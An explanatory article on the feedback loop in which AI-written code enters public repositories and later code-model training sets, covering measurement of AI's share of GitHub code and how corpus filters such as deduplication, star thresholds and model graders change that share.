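# What happens to code models when their training data fills with AI-written code

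## How code models learn from public code, and how their output returns to it

A code model is a language model trained to write, complete or edit program code. Code models power assistants such as GitHub Copilot, and they learned much of what they know about programming from public code, the source files that people publish in repositories (project folders) on sites like GitHub. Part of that public code now comes from code models themselves. Agents are programs in which a model edits files and runs commands with little supervision. In October 2026 they were starting 40 percent of the pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) on GitHub, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe*. New models therefore learn in part from what older models wrote. Some researchers fear that repeating this over many generations will cause model collapse, in which models lose rare patterns and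 later quality. Meanwhile, many labs deliberately generate code for training because they expect it to improve their models.

### Training on code

A model reads code as a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text such as `return`, an opening bracket or half of a variable name. In training, the model receives the start of a file and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that this token would get a slightly higher probability another time. For a file of N tokens, training pushes down the average loss:

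loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all tokens, of log p(token | the tokens before it)

This formula doesn't depend on whether the code works. Suppose 8% of public files that query a database paste the user's input straight into the query, which lets an attacker run their own commands. Training pushes the model to do the same in about 8% of such files. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) makes this point formally for a model that trains on its own samples. This procedure teaches the model to imitate those samples, and any pressure towards correct code has to come from whoever selects them.

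Labs call the long first stage of training pre-training. It runs over trillions of tokens of code and other text, most of which nobody at the lab has read. Post-training follows, using much less data, selected much more carefully. It draws on worked examples of good answers, human ratings, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score, often from automatic tests, determines which attempts to reinforce. The data for the two stages can have quite different cutoff dates. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the pre-training data runs to September 2025 and the post-training data to May 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve model-written code. Fine-tuning is the general term for continuing to train a finished model on a narrower set of data. Researchers who study the loop on a small scale usually fine-tune, since pre-training a new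 model for every generation costs far more.

### Pass@1 and perplexity

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) shaped how later work measured code models. They worked at OpenAI on Codex, whose descendants powered GitHub Copilot. Earlier studies had scored a program by how closely its text matched a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. Chen and colleagues instead ran each program against tests. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems, each with a short description of a Python function and an average of 7.7 tests. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing exercise sets, and a model trained on those solutions can reproduce them.

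Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. One attempt per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers generate many, say n = 200, count the c attempts that pass every test, and average c/n over the problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The estimate for each problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and it reduces to c/n when k = 1. Pass@1 does not measure variety or security. A model that repeats one correct program 200 times scores the same as a model that writes 200 different correct programs, and a program can pass all its tests and still have a security hole.

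Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a given model. It is the exponential of the average loss above. If a model gives the four tokens of a short line the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the line's perplexity is about 2.8, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely options. Code with low perplexity is predictable but not necessarily correct, since a very common bug is also very predictable. Another model may give the same line a quite different perplexity. Researchers use perplexity to test how well a model has learned a body of code, and sometimes to choose data. In one arm of their experiments, Song and colleagues had a model write 20,000 programs and kept for training the quarter with the lowest perplexity under that same model.

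### What a public code corpus is

The largest open collection of code for training models is The Stack v3, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released in 2026. To build it, Hugging Face merged two lists of GitHub repositories and downloaded a single snapshot of each project, finishing on August 7, 2025. The raw crawl covered 224 million repositories. Hugging Face then removed files with restrictive licences, near-duplicates, files that looked machine-generated, and files with too few letters or very long lines. This left 15.9 terabytes of code in 713 programming languages, about 4.9 trillion tokens. Developers can ask the company to remove their code.

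The Stack v2 took its files from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the training mix also included GitHub issues, pull requests, documentation and notebooks. Most companies don't publish their training data or the rules they used to build it, so the open datasets have to stand in for the closed ones.

Corpora also differ in how much of a project's history they contain. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) distinguishes snapshots, which hold only the latest version of each file; full-file histories, which hold every version; and edit corpora, which contain the changes themselves. The Stack v3 is a snapshot. Snapshots leave out AI-written lines that developers deleted before the crawl, while full-file histories keep them.

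### The loop, step by step

Song and colleagues outline a loop in which a model's code ends up on GitHub, labs collect GitHub's contents for their next round of training, and a later model picks up the habits of an earlier one. The loop depends on several intermediate steps, and it can weaken or break at any of them.

The feedback loop begins when a developer or an agent asks a model for code. The model samples tokens from its learned probabilities, so its typical habits appear most often. Varied requests weaken the loop, as does the code already in the file, which pulls the model towards the project's conventions. Code that a person writes without a model's help breaks the loop and counts as fresh data, unless the person is copying a model's style from memory.

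Someone then accepts the result, edits it or throws it away. The machine-learning researcher Yarin Gal told Communications of the ACM that people do not post everything a chatbot produces, and the rubbish they hold back never reaches a training set. An agent may make this choice without human review, and the selection is then only as good as the checks the agent runs. Code can also reach a training set without ever appearing in a public repository. According to a notice beside GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science*, from April 24 GitHub trains its own models on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of people on Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out.

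In careful projects, testing and review come next. A developer saves work as commits, which are recorded changes to a repository, and opens a pull request asking to merge them into the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues can comment line by line before the merge, and automatic checks can build the program, run its tests and scan it for known weaknesses. In the loop, a pull request is a gate, a rule that decides which generated code survives. Compilers and tests are external gates because they apply the same standard even when the model gets worse. A model that judges its own code is a self-gate, and an AI reviewer closely related to the model that wrote the code is close to one. Plenty of public code passes through no gate. For instance, The Stack v3 includes a practice navigation bar with five commits and no stars (bookmarks GitHub users give to projects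 they like), which very likely nobody reviewed.

Private repositories probably keep more AI-written code out of public training data than anything else does. GitHub's *Octoverse* counted 63 percent of the site's repositories as public in 2025, but 81.5 percent of that year's contributions went to private ones, according to It's FOSS in *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. Crawlers cannot access private code, so AI-written code inside a company stays out of public corpora, though it may return to a model that the company trains for itself.

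A crawler then collects code that is public on a certain day, but it can miss a great deal. Hugging Face took only each repository's default branch, normally the main version, and skipped forks (copies of other people's projects) with fewer than five stars. The crawl date also determines how soon models' output can enter new training data. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, current models' stated training cutoffs run from June 2024 to June 2026, so some can learn from code a few months old, while others cannot have seen any from the past two years.

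Filters remove some of the collected code. Removing near-duplicates should weaken the loop when a model has given thousands of people the same file, but the usual method compares short runs of tokens and often misses copies whose variables have been renamed. *SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that catches such copies by ignoring names. Hugging Face also drops files with an "auto-generated" marker in their first five lines. This catches output from compilers and build tools, but code pasted from a chatbot usually has no such marker. Some labs have a model grade the files, as *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes. A good grader removes poor code whether a person or a model wrote it, but a grader that prefers code resembling its own strengthens the loop.

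The last step is training the next model, when the lab decides how much weight to give each source. It can swap the old data for the new crawl (replacement) or add the new crawl to the old data (accumulation), and it can buy or commission fresh human code. It can also use post-training to correct habits the model learned in pre-training. The next model may come from a different company, since public code written by one firm's model can end up in the training data of all its competitors.

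### Incidental AI code and synthetic training data

Two kinds of model-written code reach training sets, and public debate tends to confuse them. Incidental AI code gets in because somebody published it, without the lab deciding to include it. The Stack v3, for example, was crawled in August 2025, when coding assistants were already in wide use. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes that the dataset must contain a substantial amount of code that models wrote or helped to write. Hugging Face did not intend to collect model output, and its dataset has no column that records who or what wrote a file.

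Synthetic training data is code or text that a lab generates on purpose. Part of Nvidia's Nemotron-Pretraining-Code dataset is synthetic. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave a model short snippets of code and had it write programming questions about them, with answers, in 11 languages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the dataset's second version pairs real repository code with model-written code reviews, rewrites, step-by-step lessons and translations into other programming languages.

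With synthetic data, the lab knows which model wrote each item and what the prompt was, and it can test the item before using it or leave it out later. With incidental code, it knows none of this for certain. Labels do not always help. The other half of the Nemotron dataset is labeled "non-synthetic", which means that Nvidia took it from GitHub, but a model may well have written some of it. Evidence about one kind of data also does not carry over to the other. If tested synthetic exercises improve a model in an experiment, that is little evidence about the effect of unreviewed code from abandoned repositories. Nor can we infer much about a lab that tests everything from a model that collapses when trained on its own raw output.

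### Three claims to test

Critics of the loop fear that it will make solutions less varied, make certain bugs more common, and entrench particular tools and habits. All of these effects could occur without the loop. If a million developers ask the same model for a web page, the pages will look alike even if no later model trains on them. To attribute an effect to the loop, a researcher has to show that it grows both from one model to the next and with the share of AI-written code in the training data.

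The claim about variety is that newer models produce fewer distinct solutions to the same problem. Testing it requires a rule for when two solutions differ. Comparing the text is too strict, because a renamed variable would count as a new solution. Pennino and colleagues remove all names and constant values and compare the remaining structure, so a function returning `self.x` and one returning `o.y` count as the same. A researcher might also group solutions by algorithm. In either case, only programs that pass the tests should count, because incorrect programs can differ in endless ways. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, must also stay fixed. If models that learned from more AI-written code produce as many distinct correct solutions per problem as earlier models, or more, that would count against the claim. A fall would support it only weakly if the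 newer model also went through heavier post-training, which can narrow a model's answers by itself.

The claim about bugs is that particular mistakes become more frequent. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) warns that a shared model can put nearly the same insecure template into unrelated projects. The total number of bugs grows with the amount of code, so a better measure is the rate per opportunity, such as the share of database queries that let an attacker insert commands. Dividing the rate in a model's output by the rate in its training data gives an amplification factor. If 2 percent of the queries in the training data have the flaw and 3 percent of the model's queries do, the factor is 1.5. Factors at or below 1 across many models would be evidence against the claim, as would a falling rate in public code while the AI-written share of it rises.

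Entrenchment is the feared cycle in which models recommend what is already common, developers accept it, and the next corpus contains even more of it. It can be measured by the share of new projects needing a web framework, for example, that choose the most popular one. Design habits, such as a standard way of handling errors, can be counted the same way. Popular tools also gain ground because they are good, and did so long before code models existed, so a rising share proves little unless it is compared with the trend before assistants or with code that people wrote by hand in the same months. If the leading libraries grow no faster than they used to, and newly released ones still find users at the old pace, the entrenchment claim fails.

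## How much public code AI now writes

These effects can build up through the loop only if a good deal of AI-written code reaches public repositories. Estimates for 2026 run from under 1 percent of commits in fifteen widely used projects to over 40 percent of pull requests across GitHub. Much of that spread comes from what people count and where. Some researchers count the labels that coding tools attach to their output. One group trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions by their style, and GitHub publishes what it can detect on its own platform.

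### Counting the labels that tools leave

Most agents can commit their own work, and many sign it. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual signatures. An agent typically adds a line at the end of the commit message naming itself as co-author, and less often its own account appears as the author. Projects that use agents also tend to contain files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which hold standing instructions for the agent. Developers can turn the signatures off, which takes one setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Code that a developer accepts from an autocomplete tool or pastes from a chatbot has no signature. Counting signatures therefore gives a lower bound on AI use, since it misses a lot of AI-written code and rarely mistakes human code for AI code.

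Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of more than 50 agents. As of February 21, 2026, 12.08 percent of the projects contained an agent's files, and 11.51 percent of the rest had commits signed by an agent, for a total of 22.2 percent. A looser reading of the evidence gives 28.66 percent. A project counts even if only one of its thousands of commits is signed, so these figures show how widely agents had spread but put only a loose limit on how much code they had written. Younger projects used agents more often, but the researchers were surprised that large and mature projects had otherwise adopted them about as often as small ones.

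The lowest estimate comes from *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* by RedMonk, an analyst firm. RedMonk picked fifteen projects that other software relies on, five each with small, medium and large contributor bases, and examined their roughly 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026. Only a few dozen, less than 1 percent, were signed. Two projects accounted for 73 percent of the signed commits, and almost half of the fifteen had none. RedMonk deliberately favored projects written in C, an old language common in operating systems and cryptography, and warned that this might bias the result.

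A wider count of the same kind covers 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most depended-on packages in sixteen package registries, the catalogues from which developers install other people's code. The share of signed commits in these repositories rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. Most of the rise came in February and March, when Claude Code's co-author line suddenly became common. Ten repositories supplied about 41 percent of the signed commits, and more than four fifths of the active repositories had none all year. The count also helps explain RedMonk's low figure. Looking for four kinds of signature instead of RedMonk's two raised the share by only about half a percentage point, while moving from RedMonk's fifteen projects to the wider set raised it by about three.

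The developer Paul Kinlan's script, *ai-commit-6month.sh*, uses GitHub's search service to count public commits that carry an AI tool's co-author line or come from an agent's account. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) gives the results. In the week of September 29, 2025, Claude Code signed about 180,000 of 27.7 million public commits, or 0.7 percent. In the week of March 16, 2026, it signed 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5 percent, and all AI tools together accounted for roughly 5 percent.

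Weekly public commits more than doubled in those six months, growing by about 30 million. Commits signed by Claude Code grew by 2.4 million, or 8 percent of that increase. Unsigned AI work probably explains much of the rest, though the signatures alone can't confirm it. Nothing else that happened that winter would obviously have led people to commit twice as much.

Measured AI shares are higher for pull requests than for commits. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that the share of pull requests co-authored by an agent rose from 2 percent in October 2025 to 10 percent in May 2026 across a million repositories of critical open source software. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found an agent's mark on 32.5 percent of the pull requests it sampled from public GitHub as a whole, in data through September 27, 2026.

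In its latest complete week, in late October, Amplifying's tracker attributed about 1.6 million public pull requests to Claude Code and 334,000 to OpenAI's Codex, which came second. The tracker counts only Codex pull requests opened by OpenAI's cloud service, so the real gap is probably smaller. Still, when one model family writes most public agent code, later models are most likely to encounter its habits in their training data.

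### Recognising AI code by its style

Code that no AI tool has signed can still look as if a model wrote it. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect such code. They began with about 4,000 Python functions that they were confident people had written, many of them from GitHub in 2018, before capable code models existed. For each function, one model described in English what it did, and a second model wrote a new function from the description alone. They used two models because one that had read the original might have copied it. This gave them pairs of functions that did the same job, one written by a person and one by a model.

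They then fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, a model that represents a function by its tokens, its comments and the way data moves between its variables, to predict which function in a pair was written by AI. On functions it had not seen in training, the classifier reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.964, which means it scores a random AI function higher than a random human function about 96 percent of the time.

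The researchers ran it on 31 million functions from Python projects on GitHub, from 2019 to 2024. They kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80 percent of the lines, so the results describe new or rewritten code. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1 percent of the Python functions that contributors in the United States published in December 2024. The version that Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title covers 160,097 developers and gives a figure of 29 percent. The researchers' institute, Complexity Science Hub, reports in *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* that the US share was around 5 percent in 2022. At the end of 2024, the share was 24 percent in France, 23 in Germany, 20 in India, 15 in Russia and 12 in China. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code, and experienced ones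 for 27 percent.

These figures cover the period before agents were common. Nine months later, signed commits made up less than 1 percent of public commits, so most of the AI use the classifier detected must have been unlabeled.

### Correcting the classifier's raw share

The share of functions that a classifier flags as AI-written is not the share that AI wrote. It misses some AI functions and flags some human ones. The true positive rate is the share of AI functions that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human functions that it flags by mistake. Flagged functions come from both groups, so:

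observed share = true positive rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that Daniotti and colleagues used throughout:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of AI-written functions and 10 percent of human-written ones (these rates are made up for illustration). In a sample of 1,000 functions, 300 of them written by AI, it flags 270 of the AI functions and 70 of the 700 human ones. That is 340 in all, so the observed share is 34 percent. The formula gives (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30, which is the true share.

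The correction matters most when AI code is rare. With the same classifier, an observed share of 12 percent means a true share of only 2.5 percent, and about four in five of the flagged functions were written by humans. The formula corrects the estimated share but doesn't identify which functions were wrongly flagged, so a classifier can be good enough to estimate a share and still be a poor tool for cleaning training data.

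Researchers measure the two rates on their own test set, where they know who wrote what. The weak point is the assumption that the same rates hold for code on GitHub. If the classifier flagged 15 percent of the human code there, an observed share of 34 percent would mean a true share of 25 percent. If it instead caught only 70 percent of the AI code there, the true share would be 40 percent.

The estimate could be too high or too low. People's coding style has changed since 2018, partly because they read so much AI code, and this would push the estimate up. Daniotti and colleagues added later human functions to guard against this, but they took them from benchmark exercises, which don't look much like ordinary project code. Their AI examples came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. AI code that developers have edited, or that came from a model with a different style, would be harder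 to detect, which would push the estimate down.

The corrected US share for 2020, before GitHub Copilot, is about zero, which makes the false positive rate credible for that year. No similar check exists for 2024 because no one has a large sample of ordinary code from that year known to involve no AI. Applying the classifier to code from 2026 would also require retraining it on current models' output.

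### What GitHub reports

GitHub published its annual Octoverse report on October 28, 2026. The share of pull requests started by agents rose from 17 percent in March to more than 40 percent in September, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. GitHub counts a pull request if it detects that an agent wrote the first draft, even if people change it afterwards, and it calls the total a minimum. The count doesn't measure the share of lines that agents wrote. Pull requests started by agents tended to be broader, with 87 percent changing more than one file, compared with 79 percent of the others.

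The floor is probably well below the real level. If the roughly 18 million pull requests that agents started in March were 17 percent of the total, there were about 108 million in all, and 90 million had no detected agent. In September, 110 million at 40 percent gives a total of about 275 million, with about 165 million having no detected agent. So the number of pull requests that GitHub doesn't credit to agents nearly doubled in six months. People working without AI are unlikely to have produced that increase. Some of it must come from agents that GitHub failed to detect, and some from developers who used AI to write the code and opened the pull request themselves.

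The volume of activity has grown just as fast. Rojas gives 34.3 billion commits for the year to September 30, 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. Merged pull requests reached 1.3 billion, up from 402 million two years earlier. Most of the acceleration is recent. In August, GitHub said that commits had doubled in four months and that the traffic had contributed to an outage (Campbell, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, 2026). There were 7.38 billion commits in September, more than five times the count for September 2025 (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's*, 2026). GitHub said the pickup began around June and mentioned better models and agent tools, but did not credit any one cause.

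Growth figures from different reports can't always be compared. GitHub had reported nearly 1 billion commits for 2025, but its new total for roughly the same period is thirteen times as large, so it must have changed what it counts. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, as saying in April that commits were on pace to rise from 1 billion in 2025 to 14 billion in 2026. That is a fourteenfold increase, but the later figures, which count both years the same way, show an increase of about 2.7-fold.

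The biggest problem with using these numbers to study the loop is that they include code no crawler can read. According to EconoTimes, the report's activity totals "generally include public and private repositories". Rojas puts public open source contributions, a looser unit than commits, at 2.5 billion, a little more than double the previous year's total. So public activity is growing fast too, though probably not as fast as the headline totals.

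Amplifying's tracker gives a rough estimate of what share of the agents' pull requests are public. Its weekly counts for the main agents add up to about 2.1 million, or around 9 million a month, about a twelfth of GitHub's 110 million. The real public share is likely higher because GitHub can probably detect more agents than an outsider can, but most agent-started pull requests would still be in private repositories.

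### Why the estimates disagree

| Sample | Unit | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Python contributors (Daniotti and colleagues) | Functions, judged by style | End of 2024 | 29% |
| 128,018 GitHub projects (Robbes and colleagues) | Projects with any trace of an agent | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| All public repositories (Conffab) | Signed commits | One week in March 2026 | About 5% |
| Fifteen widely used projects (RedMonk) | Signed commits | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
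| One million critical repositories (AI World) | Pull requests with an agent as co-author | May 2026 | 10% |
| 5,682 critical repositories | Signed commits | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| Sampled public pull requests (Amplifying) | Pull requests with an agent's mark | September 2026 | 32.5% |
| GitHub, public and private (Rojas) | Pull requests with an agent's first draft | September 2026 | Over 40% |

AI's measured share of public code depends heavily on whether a study counts projects, commits or lines. If a project has ten commits, and an agent signs one that adds 900 lines while people write nine that add 20 lines each, AI's share is 10 percent of the commits and 83 percent of the lines. A survey of projects would count it only as a project that uses agents. The gap is smaller in real projects but runs in the same direction. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help were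 larger than commits people made alone, so the share of signed commits understates the share of signed code.

Counting pull requests, by contrast, overstates AI's share of public code. Agents are designed to work through pull requests, while people with small projects often commit straight to the main version. This is probably the main reason agents started 17 percent of GitHub's pull requests in March, while signed commits were about 5 percent of public commits.

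The widest gap between estimates comes from whether a study looks for signatures or style. The classifier attributed 29 percent of US Python functions to AI at the end of 2024, while Claude Code's signature was on 0.7 percent of public commits in September 2025. AI use did not fall in between. Most of the difference comes from AI use that leaves no signature. Part of it arises because Python programmers in the United States used AI more than most, and because the classifier looked only at functions that someone had just written or mostly rewritten.

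In March 2026 the share of signed commits was about 5 percent both in the 5,682 critical repositories and across all public code, so critical projects as a group were not far behind the rest. RedMonk's fifteen projects are the exception, perhaps because of C or the rules and tastes of a few maintainers. In a sample that small, one enthusiastic maintainer can change the result. The gap between critical projects and the rest may have widened by the summer, since the share for all public pull requests had passed 30 percent by September.

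No one has measured the share of lines in newly published code that models wrote in 2026, which is the figure a lab would most want. The nearest evidence is Amplifying's 32.5 percent of public pull requests, which leaves out everything unsigned, and the 29 percent that the classifier found in one language and country before agents came into wide use. Based on these figures, a third is a cautious estimate for new public code in autumn 2026, and more than half would not be surprising. The share is probably above average in Python and JavaScript and well below it in old C projects.

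### From new code to the whole corpus

All of these estimates concern new code, which is a flow. A training corpus is a stock. It holds whatever has piled up over the years, and most of the code in it may date from before assistants existed. The AI share of the corpus is therefore lower than the AI share of new code, and how quickly it catches up depends on how much new code arrives:

AI share of corpus = AI code added so far / (starting stock + all code added so far)

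This example uses invented numbers. A corpus starts with 100 units of human-written code. In the first year, people add 6 units and AI adds 4. In the first three columns, AI keeps writing 40 percent of new code, while the yearly volume of new code stays flat, doubles or triples each year. In the last column, the volume doubles each year, but people keep writing 6 units a year and AI writes the rest.

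| Year | Flat volume | Volume doubles | Volume triples | Volume doubles, all growth from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 9.2% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 16.5% | 22.6% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% | 50.4% |

In the first three columns, AI's share of the corpus approaches 40 percent, and faster growth only gets it there sooner. The share reaches 20 percent when the code added since the start equals the original stock. That takes ten years if the volume of new code stays flat, about three and a half if it doubles each year, and less than three if it triples. In the last column the limit itself rises, because AI's share of new code climbs from 40 percent in the first year to more than 90 percent in the fourth.

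Based on GitHub's numbers, the actual situation is somewhere between the second column and the last. Public contributions have roughly doubled in a year. Pull requests without a detected agent have also grown, so people working without AI, or with AI that GitHub can't detect, are still contributing. Activity is an imperfect measure of how much code is added, though. An agent that saves its work after every small step makes many commits but adds little text, and commits that only delete or rearrange lines add nothing to a corpus.

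Willison reports that people and agents were creating 30.3 million new GitHub repositories a month by the time of the Octoverse report, twice the rate of the year before. If 63 percent of them are public, the share GitHub gave for all its repositories in 2025, about 19 million new public repositories appear each month. At that rate, it would take about a year to add as many repositories as the 224 million in the raw crawl for The Stack v3, although a large share of the new ones will be abandoned experiments with very little code.

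## Which AI-written code reaches a training set

A published file has to pass a series of filters before a model learns from it. In the open recipes described here, corpus builders designed these filters to avoid legal trouble, copies and junk, and none is aimed at AI-written code. The filters still change AI's share of the corpus, because AI-written files tend to differ from human-written ones in age, popularity and amount of commenting.

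Suppose a developer asked an agent in spring 2025 for a Python script that fetches weather forecasts, then published it in a new repository that never received a star. Whether any model learns from this script depends on how the model's training data is selected.

### Licences and dates

Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Stack v2*, found no licence on record for 97 percent of the repositories they collected. They ran a licence detector on files with names like LICENSE or README and applied each result to all files in the same part of the project. They dropped code under commercial and copyleft licences but kept files with no licence. Copyleft licences oblige people who reuse code to share the result on the same terms. Hugging Face did the same for The Stack v3. The weather script therefore passes even if its owner never chose a licence. The rule removes some of the best-known older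 projects, such as the Linux kernel, because they are copyleft, so it may raise AI's share slightly.

The crawl date matters more. The Stack v2 holds code up to September 2023. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe for training code models, used GitHub code up to November 2023. The weather script is too new for both, but The Stack v3 could include it. Old corpora also stay in use. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports that the model's raw code came mainly from The Stack v2 and a large extraction from GitHub, so even a 2026 model learns partly from code that predates agents.

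Models may have written roughly 8 percent of the raw code collected for Stack v3. The collection grew from 67.5 terabytes in v2 to 113.7 in v3, so about 40 percent of v3 may be code that appeared after v2's cutoff. The estimate assumes that models wrote a fifth of that newer code. The true figure could easily be half or double 8 percent, because the fifth is a guess based on the classifier estimates for 2022 and 2024, and the builders collected the two versions differently.

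### Removing copies

Public code is repetitive. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75 percent of their files were exact copies of others, mainly because developers fork projects and paste code. They kept 30 million of 486 million Python files on GitHub after removing exact and near copies.

To find near-copies, builders split each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and measure how many runs two files share:

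J = runs found in both files / runs found in either file

Suppose a 500-token file uses a variable 10 times. Renaming the variable changes about 50 of the file's roughly 500 runs, so the two versions share 450 runs out of 550, and J is 0.82. If the file uses the variable 20 times, J falls to 0.67.

Comparing every pair of files would take too long, so builders use a shortcut called MinHash. A set of random functions gives each run a number, and for each function the program records the smallest number in the file. Two files get the same smallest number with probability J. The program then groups these numbers into b bands of r numbers each, and treats two files as possible copies only if at least one whole band matches. The chance of that is:

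1 − (1 − J^r)^b

Huang and colleagues used 16 bands of 128 numbers. Two files with J = 0.95 then have about a 2 percent chance of matching, and two with J = 0.99 have a chance above 99 percent, so the step catches little besides nearly identical files. Hugging Face instead groups files from J = 0.7 upwards and keeps one per group. If a thousand people publish lightly edited versions of the same chatbot answer, The Stack v3 would keep very few of them, while the *OpenCoder* settings would let most through.

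The rule for choosing which copy of a file to keep also affects how much of the training set is AI-written. Hugging Face keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars, breaking ties by most forks, then a permissive licence, then the oldest repository. This will usually keep a human original over an AI-assisted rewrite. Huang and colleagues prefer the copy with the most stars and the latest commit, which gives the rewrite a better chance of being kept.

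Removing duplicates probably raises the AI-written share of the training data. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code that developers had marked in comments as written by an AI tool with older, human-written code from the same projects. About 28 percent of the human lines were duplicates, compared with 14 percent of the AI lines. The study counted duplicated lines within its own sample, so the gap may be different for whole files across GitHub.

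Some training corpora are built from full-file histories, and Chopra calculated that a typical repository's history contains the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. Exact matching removes none of these copies because each version differs slightly from the last. Near-duplicate removal cuts them to about two, but the widely used script that Chopra tested ignores dates when choosing which version to keep, and it kept an old version of about half of all files. Sorting the versions newest first raised the share of files kept in their current form to 94 percent. Ignoring dates has probably kept some recent AI-written edits out of training sets built from histories, and fixing this would let them in.

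### Rules against junk

The filter for auto-generated files depends on exact wording. Lozhkov and colleagues looked for five phrases, including "auto-generated" and "this file is generated". A file with the header "Generated by ChatGPT" would pass because the header contains none of these, but one with the header "This file is generated by ChatGPT" would be filtered out. The weather script probably has neither kind of header.

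Some recipes delete the label that marks code as auto-generated but keep the code. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes stripping licence notices and auto-generated headers from files before training. The recipe also drops code in Python 2, an obsolete version of the language. Humans wrote nearly all of that code. For most languages, the recipe keeps a repository only if at least 20 percent of its code files import another file in the project. This rule would exclude the weather script because it stands alone.

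Filters based on a file's appearance tend to favour AI-written code. *MidTool* (2026) still uses the limits on line count, line length and proportion of letters that StarCoder, an open code model, introduced in 2023. Models seldom write thousand-character lines or paste in large blocks of data, so their code should pass these checks easily. *SantaCoder* (2023) tested a rule that comments must make up at least 1 percent of a file, which removed 20 percent of the data by volume. Mao and colleagues found more comments in AI-written files than in human-written ones, so such a rule would raise the share of AI-written code in the training set.

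Popularity filters tend to remove AI-written code that nobody uses. The *SantaCoder* team found that more than 40 percent of files came from repositories with no stars, so even a low threshold removes a lot of code. Huang and colleagues trained one small model on all their code and another only on code from repositories with at least five stars. The second had a lower training loss but did worse on benchmarks, which they attributed to less varied data. Labs still filter by stars. *daVinci-LLM* requires at least 10 for the repositories its team crawled. *Seed-Coder*, from the Chinese company ByteDance, takes commit data only from repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance.

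These thresholds exclude the weather script and probably most of the abandoned experiments that agents have produced, but not AI-written changes to popular projects. A popularity filter therefore lets in less AI-written code, and the code it lets in is probably better because changes to popular projects are more likely to have passed human review.

### When a language model grades the files

Fixed rules can't measure how well code is designed, so some labs have a language model grade it. For *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance had another company's model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, rate 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, ran it on all its GitHub data and dropped the lowest-scoring tenth. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a similar small scorer, which sorts files into quality levels.

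ByteDance's published instructions tell the rater to reward comments, good names, consistent formatting and docstrings (short descriptions at the top of functions). Chat models usually write code this way. The instructions also tell the rater to give zero to auto-generated files, such as those marked "generated by Django" (a web framework), so a strict rater might reject a file credited to ChatGPT. But the small scorer had trouble recognising files that deserved zero, and most AI-written files contain no such credit.

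There is little direct evidence that such scorers favour AI-written code. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models favoured model-like output when judging chat answers and summaries, not code. None of these recipes reports a proper test, which would have a scorer rate pairs of files that do the same job equally well, one written by a person and one by a model. ByteDance compared three raters, including GPT-4 Turbo, and found that their scores agreed. This makes a quirk of one model unlikely, but all three could share a bias.

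ByteDance found and corrected a bias towards tidy presentation when it graded web pages. Online shops and documentation scored high because of their standard formatting, while forums scored low even when their content was valuable. If code scorers have a similar bias, it would raise the scores of AI-written files, which are usually neatly formatted.

When a scorer favors AI-written code, the rise in AI's share of the data depends on how much a lab discards. If models wrote 30 percent of the files and a lab dropped the lowest-scoring tenth, all of it human-written, AI's share would rise only to 33 percent. If the lab kept only the best third, and AI-written files were twice as likely as human ones to be kept, AI's share would rise to 46 percent.

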